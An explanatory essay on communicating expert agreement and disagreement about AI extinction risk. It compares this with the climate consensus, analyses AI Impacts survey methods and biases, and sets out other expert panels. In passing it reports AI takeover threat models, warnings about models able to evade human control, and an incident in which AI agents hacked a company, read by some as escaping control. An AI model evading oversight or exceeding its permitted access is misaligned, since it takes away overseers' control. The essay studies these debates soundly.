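# Communicating expert consensus and disagreement about AI extinction risk

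## What is a consensus message, and why is AI extinction risk a hard case?

A *consensus message* is a statement to an audience about how many experts agree on a claim. The best-known example is "97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming", which campaigners and teachers have repeated for more than a decade. It is less clear whether anyone could honestly write such a sentence about AI extinction risk, the possibility that AI will kill all humans. Prominent AI researchers publicly contradict one another about it, and most of what they dispute lies in the future.

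### Where the 97% came from

One of the clearest early arguments that perceptions of expert agreement matter came from the side that wanted less climate policy. In a 2002 strategy memo on the environment, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz told his party that voters believed scientists had reached no consensus about global warming. If voters came to think the science was settled, he wrote, "their views about global warming will change accordingly", according to passages quoted in CorpWatch's *USA: Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy*. He therefore told Republicans to keep "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate", while conceding that the scientific debate was closing against them. Luntz later changed his mind about the climate, telling a committee of Senate Democrats, "It's happening." His warning in *Testimony of Dr. Frank I. Luntz* (2019) that "Frightening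 people is easy, but it paralyzes them" may also be relevant to messages about extinction, though he gave no data for it.

Luntz wanted to keep *perceived consensus* low. This is the share of experts that a member of the public believes agrees with a claim. A voter who guesses that six in ten climate scientists blame humans has a perceived consensus of 60%. If the true share is 97%, that voter's *consensus gap* is 37 points. Psychologists have since turned the memo's reasoning into a hypothesis called the *gateway belief model*, in which raising perceived consensus changes a person's own beliefs and worry, and through them support for action. In this model, a woman who learns that nearly all climate scientists agree would become surer that humans are warming the planet, worry more, and end up favouring a carbon tax. Researchers still argue over the results of experiments testing whether this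 happens.

Researchers began counting experts in earnest soon after the memo. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes reported on 928 abstracts, published in refereed journals from 1993 to 2003, that she had found by searching for "global climate change". Her article misstated the search phrase as "climate change", which *Science* corrected in *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005). Three quarters of the abstracts explicitly or implicitly accepted that humans are changing the climate, and none disagreed. The remaining quarter dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

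Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman sent an online survey to 10,257 Earth scientists in 2009. Of the 3,146 who responded, 82% said that human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures. Agreement rose with specialisation, from 47% among economic geologists to 97.4% among respondents who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. That last figure comes from only 77 people, 75 of whom said yes. Because seven in ten invitations went unanswered, the survey was also open to *non-response bias*, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. If scientists who doubted human influence were less likely to respond, the survey overstated agreement.

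*Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013), the study that made the number famous, went back to analyzing papers. Volunteers from a climate website rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two of them rated each abstract separately, seeing only the title and text. Their seven-point scale ran from an explicit statement that humans are the main cause of recent warming to an explicit statement that humans cause less than half of it. The two raters initially disagreed about a third of the time. After they compared notes, 16% of the ratings still differed, and a third person settled those. For the headline result, the team combined the top three points of the scale, so an abstract that only implied a human contribution counted as an endorsement, as did one that put the human share above half.

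On that count, 3,896 abstracts endorsed human-caused warming, 78 rejected it and 40 treated the cause as uncertain. The other 7,930, about two thirds of the total, took no position. The 97% figure covers only the 4,014 abstracts that took a position, of which 97.1% endorsed human-caused warming. The slogan about "97% of climate scientists" fits Doran and Zimmerman's 77 specialists better than it fits the paper that made it famous.

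Two thirds of the abstracts stated no position, but this probably matters less than it seems. Cook and colleagues also invited 8,547 authors to rate their own papers in full, and 1,200 replied. By these authors' ratings, only 35.5% of the papers took no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed the consensus. Scientists seldom use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept. The rating rules do affect the results considerably, though. For Oreskes's search phrase and years, Cook's stricter raters found endorsement in 28% of abstracts and Oreskes found it in 75%, but neither found a rejection.

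Critics questioned the study's procedure. *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016) objected that the study omitted tests for systematic differences between raters and left many abstracts unaccounted for, but it conceded that clearing up such points would establish the study as "our best estimate of the consensus". Cook and colleagues acknowledged that their raters all shared the view they were counting. These complaints are fair, but they mainly affect the precision of the figure. With 78 rejections in nearly twelve thousand abstracts, the error would have to be very large for the field to be divided.

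The figure spread quickly. *97% Global Warming Consensus Meets Resistance from Scientific Denialism* (Common Dreams, 2013), by one of the study's co-authors, describes hundreds of media stories and a tweet by President Obama to 31 million followers. Cook publicised the figure using Luntz's reasoning for the opposite purpose. If people think scientists disagree, he said in Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, then "we might as well wait until the scientists work it out". Some people who accept the science dislike the tactic. Skeptical Science, the website whose volunteers did the rating, has responded to the sociologist Warren Pearce and his colleagues, who think the message is counter-productive.

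### A finding, a forecast and a judgement of priority

"Humans are warming the planet" is a finding about something already under way, and researchers can check it against measurements. An outsider can reasonably treat their agreement as evidence, because many people able to find an error have looked for one.

Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire because many houses have burned. Forecasters have no record of past human extinctions to work from, and nobody would survive one to check their forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, AI pioneer and one of the most prominent people warning about the technology, has said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

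Forecasts are also hard to put into a consensus message because the message then has two percentages, the share of experts and the probability they give, and readers can confuse them. "A tenth of experts expect extinction" describes a minority view, while "experts give extinction a one-in-ten chance" describes a shared estimate. Suppose five researchers put the chance at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The *median estimate*, the middle answer when ranked, is 5%. The *mean estimate*, the arithmetic average, is 20%, because one very high answer pulls it up. All five agree that the chance is at least 1%, and two of the five that it is at least 10%. A campaigner can therefore report that "100% of experts agree" or "40% of experts agree" from the same five answers by changing the threshold. The climate message has this problem to a lesser degree, since it depends on how strong an endorsement must be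 to count, but that choice barely changes which side has the majority.

The event also needs careful wording. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks for the chance that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This *extinction-or-disempowerment question* is broader than extinction alone because it also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose all control over their affairs. Other studies put questions about AI to *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts who are usually not specialists in the subject. One might be an accountant who has given probabilities for hundreds of elections and wars, and whose 70% predictions came true about 70% of the time. Such a record is evidence of skill, but it comes from questions that resolve within a few years.

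A judgement of priority is the view that a problem deserves urgent work. It depends on both a forecast and values, such as how much we owe to people not yet born and what else the money could do. Two researchers may both put the chance of extinction at 2% and disagree about whether governments should act on it. Researchers may also agree that governments should act even though their forecasts differ tenfold. This made it possible for many experts to sign a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk a global priority but gave no probability.

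Climate change also involves forecasts and priorities, but the 97% consensus does not cover them. Oreskes wrote in 2004 that the question of what to do about climate change was still open. Claims about AI extinction are almost entirely forecasts and priorities, though there are findings on related questions. According to International Business Times, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems cannot take control of humanity. A consensus message on that point might be accurate, but it would not settle the main dispute, because the people who warn of extinction are talking about later systems.

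### Who warns, who doubts, and what they say about each other

In a BBC interview in September 2026, reported by International Business Times, Hinton accepted 10% as a reasonable figure for the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Hinton and chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon" and that deploying them would be unacceptable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declines to give a modest percentage. He and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone. They say that nothing stops AI at the human level, that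 the goals engineers specify in training will not remain the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect the plan inside a neural network because they grow it instead of designing it.

The figures from those warning about AI risk are closer to estimates for different claims, though International Business Times describes them as different numbers on the same claim. Hinton's 10% is for the death of all humans within ten years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives 10–25% for a civilisational catastrophe, which some people might survive. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty is conditional on someone building the machine.

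The doubters differ among themselves at least as much. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award and now head of the start-up AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026) that he is not worried about extinction "at all" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction. According to the Korean-language article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he argued that outside mathematics and programming, today's systems mostly reproduce existing knowledge, and that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no machine with superpowers can suddenly appear.

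Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor hold a milder position. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and objects to treating it as something like a separate species. Narayanan told Mounk this year, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are "valid things to worry about", but he expects the change to take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects on the world. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus grants that AI carries many real risks and denies only that it will end the species by 2030. A count of "sceptics" would group all of these people together despite their different positions.

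Some of the dispute between the camps is about motives, which doesn't help anyone estimate how likely extinction is. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda, which he traced to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that is very concerned with AI risk, and he called Amodei "deluded". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed. On the other side, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said that his former colleagues' fear "is not a marketing stunt".

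The more useful charges are about reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. In *At a glance*, they list among their most important essays one from 2024 on this subject, whose subtitle refers to speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". People worried about extinction reply that doubters keep judging future AI by present systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models do what people intend) at Anthropic, considers today's chatbots a low extinction risk but fears systems that improve themselves. The writer Scott Alexander makes a similar complaint about the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems, bad at others, and limited by what it can learn from experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers that he needs to assume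 only that newer models are more intelligent than older ones and will at some point pass humans. Showing that such machines would kill anyone takes further argument, of the sort Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. People may get no chance to correct a mistake if self-improving systems can do years of research in weeks, but they will get many chances if change takes decades. The same event can seem to support either view. When OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, many people saw AI escaping human control, while LeCun saw "leaky and horribly designed" containment and agents that did as they were told. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, remark that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

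This raises the problem of *false balance* for journalists, which means presenting two positions as equally supported among experts when they are not. The standard example is a television debate that gives ten minutes each to a climate scientist and to someone who denies human-caused warming. The usual remedy is *weight-of-evidence reporting*, which means stating how much evidence or expert opinion supports each position. The same programme could add that rejections of human-caused warming made up fewer than 1% of nearly twelve thousand abstracts. A producer who pairs Hinton with LeCun on AI extinction risk has no comparable count of published findings to cite.

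Experts can also be wrong about each other's views. A *second-order belief* is a belief about what other people believe, such as an engineer's guess that most of her team thinks extinction talk is silly. If most of the team is worried, but each member keeps quiet because they assume the others are not, the team is in a state of *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. Coxon, a single witness from two companies, wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, a habit that could produce pluralistic ignorance.

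A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Everyone can share a worry privately without it being common knowledge. If ten colleagues each read the same alarming memo alone, they may not know that the others have read it. Once the director reads it aloud in a meeting, each of them knows that the others know. Hubinger did something similar when he answered Coxon in public, under his own name and while still employed at Anthropic, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

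## What have surveys of AI researchers found?

Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10%, while LeCun says he has no concern at all. Finding out how common each view is requires asking many researchers the same question, which AI Impacts did in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest survey, about half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a comparably bad outcome, but nine in ten of the people invited did not reply.

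### Four rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts sends its survey to everyone who published at certain leading venues in the previous year and whose email address it can find. The first two rounds covered two conferences, and rounds since 2023 have covered five conferences and a journal. This method leaves open whether published researchers are the right people to ask about extinction. The questions have hardly changed since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the rounds are fairly easy to compare.

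The main question, the extinction-or-disempowerment question, asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has three versions:

- The general version asks about "future AI advances" causing this.
- The control version asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.
- The hundred-year version is the general version with "within the next 100 years" added.

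Respondents to an older question, which dates from 2016, assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. They then divide 100% probability among possible long-run impacts on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This question appears in the table as the impact question.

| Round | Invited; response rate | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
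|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences; above 15% | Impact | – | 5% | – | At most half |
| 2022 | About 4,300; about 17% | Impact | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | | General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | At most half |
| 2022 | | Control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | At least half |
| 2023 | About 20,000; 15% | Impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
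| 2023 | | Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 2023 | | Hundred-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |
| 2024 | 19,874; 10% | General | – | 10% | 18.3% | At least half |
| 2024 | | All three versions together | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

The 2022 and 2023 results come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2022 invitation count is inferred from 738 replies at a response rate of about 17%, and any share described vaguely is inferred from the median. AI Impacts ran the last round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. The figures for that round come from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, and the mean and median match those in SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

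The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but opinion changed much less than that. People seem to answer in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until about half of the respondents give 10% or more, and then it jumps. Across the three versions of the question combined, the share giving at least 10% was somewhere between 44% and 48% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The combined mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. The year before, the mean on the impact question had fallen from 14% to 9% while the general version barely moved, so the series doesn't show a steady climb.

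Answers vary much more within a survey round than they change between rounds. The political writer Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that, in the December 2024 data, a quarter of researchers put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. His conclusion that the field can't agree on anything fits these probabilities but goes too far for the survey as a whole, since 72% of respondents in 2024 wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, about the same as the 70% who did in 2023. Respondents were split on which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

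Many respondents were optimistic about AI but still saw a risk of disaster. In 2023, 68% thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Almost two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

### Why so few people seem to answer the extinction question

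In 2023, 2,778 people took the survey, and each was randomly assigned one of three versions of the extinction question. The hundred-year version received 655 answers, the general version 1,321 and the control version 661, for a total of 2,637 people, or 95% of everyone who took part. A reader who sees only the figure for the hundred-year version could easily conclude that three quarters of the researchers skipped a question about extinction, when they were never shown that version. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, addresses this and other complaints at length in a methodology page, *FAQ* (2025).

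AI Impacts sends most of the survey's questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which lets it ask more questions without making anyone's survey longer. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and the lowest rate for any question was 90%. The 2022 samples of 149 and 162 are much smaller than the total of 738 respondents because those questions also went to only some of them.

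Random assignment also makes it possible to test the effect of wording. The groups should hold similar views on average, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the question. Grace uses this similarity to defend the 5% figure. The risk of a catastrophe at any time includes the risk of one within a hundred years, so someone who puts the second at 5% should put the first at 5% or more. Together, the three groups' answers therefore support the claim that the median researcher who replied puts the overall risk at 5% or more.

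Humans losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. Another is a war that people fight with AI weapons. The control version of the question should therefore get lower answers than the general version, but it got higher ones in both 2022 and 2023. The 2023 gap was 3.2 points in the mean, about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, some respondents did not have a settled estimate to report.

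Answers to the impact question support the same conclusion. Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered both this question and one version of the extinction question, yet the mean was 9% on the impact question and between 14% and 19% on the extinction question. For the impact question, respondents had to assume that superhuman machines exist, which should raise their estimates of the risk if it affects them at all. But they also had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which may have reminded them how much else could happen.

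It is also somewhat unclear what respondents were picturing. Grace concedes that the survey can't separate literal extinction from permanent disempowerment, and that some evidence suggests extinction makes up only a small part of the answers. Some respondents wrote in other risks, and in her experience AI researchers more often worry about things other than extinction. Shortening the result to "risk of extinction" therefore overstates what the survey measured.

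### Two dates for nearly the same event

The largest wording effect in the series is on forecasts of when machines will outperform people, not on estimates of extinction risk. AI Impacts asks some respondents when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks others when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It tells both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to leave out jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

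An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. They are decades apart in every round.

| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the peer-reviewed version published in October 2025. The last row is from Portfolio. To get each date, the team fits a smooth curve through each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averages the curves.

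Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the task question. They reach the occupation question after answering others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular surgeon may make full automation seem further away.

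Forecasts also differ greatly depending on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. Half of the respondents are given fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and the other half are given fixed years and asked for the probabilities. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. These forecasts are about the respondents' own subject, and there is no reason to think that their answers about extinction, which is further from their expertise, are any less sensitive to how the question is asked.

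The surveys can still show how forecasts have changed. If a question's wording shifts answers up or down by a similar amount each time, the effect mostly cancels when we compare rounds. Respondents answered the same question each time, and the task date has moved about two decades closer since 2016, nearly all of it after 2022. The estimates from any single round are more suspect, and a consensus message would quote those.

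### The people who did not reply

With 1,489 answers, random sampling error could shift the 51% figure by about two and a half points either way. Non-response bias could shift it much further, and a larger sample would not reduce that bias.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that worried researchers are three times as likely to reply as the others, and that 40% of the replies come from worried researchers. Write *s* for the share of worried people among the replies, *k* for how many times likelier they are to reply, and *p* for their true share of the field. Then

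*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

With *s* = 0.40 and *k* = 3, this gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 1.80), or about 18%. If anyone who gives at least 10% counts as worried, the 51% from 2024 becomes 0.51 / (0.51 + 1.47), or about 26%.

If 2,576 of 10,000 researchers are worried and a fifth of them reply to a survey, that makes about 510 answers. If only one in fifteen of the other 7,424 reply, that makes about 490. The organiser gets 1,000 answers, a response rate of 10% and a worried share of 51%, which is what AI Impacts saw in 2024. The organiser could not tell from those three numbers that the true share was a quarter.

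Grace thinks a bias anywhere near as large as a threefold difference is implausible, for several reasons. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only three pages before the survey required an answer, and extinction first appears on the third. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end. If people disliked the subject enough to avoid the survey, we would expect more of them to quit when they reached it.

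She accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly all safety researchers would be in that group. Even if everyone in that group had given extinction at least a 10% chance, removing the group would only lower the smallest of the 2023 extinction shares from 41% to about 34%.

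People can also decline a survey because they dislike it. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only twelve people used it, and two of them objected to consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace mentions an informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents decline because of their opinions. If that were right, if none of that tenth would have given 10% or more, and if all other non-respondents resembled those who replied, the share giving 10% or more in 2024 would fall from 51% to about 46%. Any larger bias would have to come from the other nine tenths, who were presumably busy or never opened the email.

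Her best evidence comes from the 2023 respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median on the extinction-or-disempowerment question was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote it, so committed worriers can't explain the 5% median.

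This is a good argument against one bias, but it doesn't show that uninterested researchers who replied think like those who didn't. Someone who finds all talk of superhuman machines silly will have thought about it very little, and may well delete an email about the future of AI progress for the same reason. The result also covers only the median in 2023, when the response rate was 15%. The rate has since fallen to 10%.

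The differences in response rates that AI Impacts could measure are modest. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they are only around a tenth of the field. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher risks, so their underrepresentation lowers the result. Neither difference is close to a factor of three, but someone's opinion of AI risk could affect whether they reply more than their sex or geography does.

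Nonresponse bias affects some claims more than others. "Half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance" is true of the 2024 respondents, but it would be false of the whole field if worried researchers were even slightly more likely to reply. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, but such researchers would not be a majority of the field if they were about 1.4 times as likely as others to reply. "A substantial minority of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance" is a much safer claim. The true share would be below a tenth only if worried researchers were more than nine times as likely to reply as everyone else.

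### Organisers with a view, and guesses without a model

Critics also point out that Grace runs the survey. She states her opinions on AI openly, and the AI Impacts blog carries her essays *Let's think about slowing down AI* and, written with Nathan Young, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. A researcher who recognised her name could guess what the survey was for.

Grace replies that few people recognise it. Four respondents mentioned her name in their written comments in 2024, and two said they knew her or knew of her. In 2022 she sent invitations under different affiliations and logos, including Oxford, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and none at all, and saw no systematic difference in replies, though she says this was not a careful experiment. The median was also 5% in 2016, when hardly anybody had heard of AI Impacts. She answers the suspicion that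 the survey is meant to please its funders by saying that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it, around $100,000, goes to paying respondents $50 each so that more kinds of people reply, which would be an odd expense if she wanted to keep the bias.

These replies deal with who takes part, but the organisers' views could matter more when they choose the questions and decide which result to put first. A team with different interests could have led with the 9% mean from the impact question in 2023, or with the fact that far more respondents worry about deepfakes than about misaligned AI. However, the wording and the competing results are all public, so readers can see these alternatives for themselves. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has published the first three rounds after peer review.

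Another objection is that nobody has a tested model of how AI could end humanity, so researchers asked for a probability can only guess. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy applies to this survey. Grace accepts much of it. She and her colleagues write in the 2023 paper that AI researchers are not known to be especially good at forecasting, and that their answers differ so much that most must be far from the truth.

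She gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people often used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Second, governments have to guess about the future whether or not they have a model, because both regulating a technology and leaving it alone depend on such a guess. She thinks it is better to ask many fairly well-informed people than to rely on the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge.

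The first reason seems stronger, because the survey can measure what researchers believe even if their beliefs are wrong. The second reason holds only if their guesses are better than other people's, which the survey can't establish. The AI Impacts figures can therefore show the public that many researchers are worried, but they are weaker evidence than the climate figure that the researchers are right.

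Finally, people who say 5% may mean something far smaller. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave risks of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this explains her results. A researcher who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to read as attempts to express a tiny probability. Those who had thought most about the subject had probably had time to correct such a mistake, yet they gave similar or slightly higher numbers. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen an effect this extreme only once, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with AI researchers.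 Until someone does, nobody knows how much their 5% estimate would change if they answered in the other format.

### A larger survey, and a much smaller number

O'Donovan and colleagues published another large survey of AI researchers in 2025. Grace says it had 53% more respondents than her 2023 survey, or about 4,250. Its response rate was 4%, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations. She objects that outsiders can't inspect how the team chose whom to invite, that the team doesn't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and that it apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

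Grace is comparing a rival survey with her own, and her points are not equally strong. AI Impacts discarded 23% of its replies in 2024, going from 2,052 to 1,580, although it explained that it had invited those people by mistake. The response rate is more serious, because at 4% even more depends on why the other 96% did not reply.

Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably this one judging by its size, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This need not contradict the 51% from AI Impacts, although a sceptic could claim it does. The 3% comes from an open question about what worries people most, which did not mention extinction or ask for a probability. A researcher who sees deepfakes spreading today might well answer "misinformation" even if they think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century.

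The AI Impacts data show the same pattern. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% thought so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Both surveys therefore suggest that most AI researchers worry more about other things than about extinction. Neither the 3% nor the 51% measures the share of the field that takes the possibility seriously.

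## Whose opinion counts as expert opinion on AI extinction?

AI Impacts treats anyone who has recently published at a leading AI venue as an expert. Other organisations have asked similar questions of people who lead AI safety work, superforecasters and researchers in a single region. Their medians range from 2% to 25%, partly because the groups hold different views and partly because the questions differed.

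### What each group answered

The highest median estimate comes from people who work on the problem. Before a 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Of those who replied that February, 59 let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

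The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives lower figures from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will lead to the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is still a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

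In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's figure for human extinction from AI this century near 3%, but doesn't identify which group gave it. The omission matters because the superforecasters were much less worried than the specialists. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the lowest 5% of participants gave about one in a million or less, and the highest 5% gave 37% or more.

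Journalists ran two smaller surveys in autumn 2026. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a number. Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% or more.

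| Group | Sample | Question | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and existential-risk leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | Specialists and superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | This century | Near 3%, group not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey, May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
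| Svenska Dagbladet, November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | AI causes extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control | Before 2050 | No median given; highest answers 60–80% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | Catastrophe caused by AI | This century | Over 40% gave at least 10% |

The summit's 25% estimate covers risks besides AI, because the question named no cause and a respondent could include nuclear war. It also covers outcomes besides extinction. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

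The word "catastrophe" covers an even wider range. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that 272 experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. IDM explains that the study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* sets the threshold at 10 million deaths, and 40% of its respondents saw at least a 5% chance of that by 2050. A tenth of humanity, by comparison, is more than 800 million people. A headline writer could describe any of these results as experts fearing an AI catastrophe.

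Some of the answers constrain one another. Sudden extinction would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, so an expert who gives that catastrophe a 10% probability should give sudden extinction no more than 10%. The same expert could consistently give disempowerment a much higher probability. The institute's two medians also depend on their scenarios, one of slow progress and one of rapid progress. Someone who accepted both medians and gave each scenario a 50% chance would arrive at 6%.

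Svenska Dagbladet's question is worded much like the AI Impacts question but covers only the period up to 2050. The Cybernews result looks close to the 51% that AI Impacts found, but Cybernews asked about a catastrophe of some kind. With only 103 respondents, random error alone could move the Cybernews result by about ten points.

That error calculation assumes a random sample, and none of the groups in the table was randomly sampled. The summit attendees, the Nordic researchers and probably the Cybernews respondents are convenience samples, meaning the organisers asked people they could easily reach. The summit's organisers acknowledge that they invited people who already share much of their outlook. The attendees' median describes that community fairly well, but quoting it as the view of AI experts in general would be misleading.

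### Knowing how to build AI

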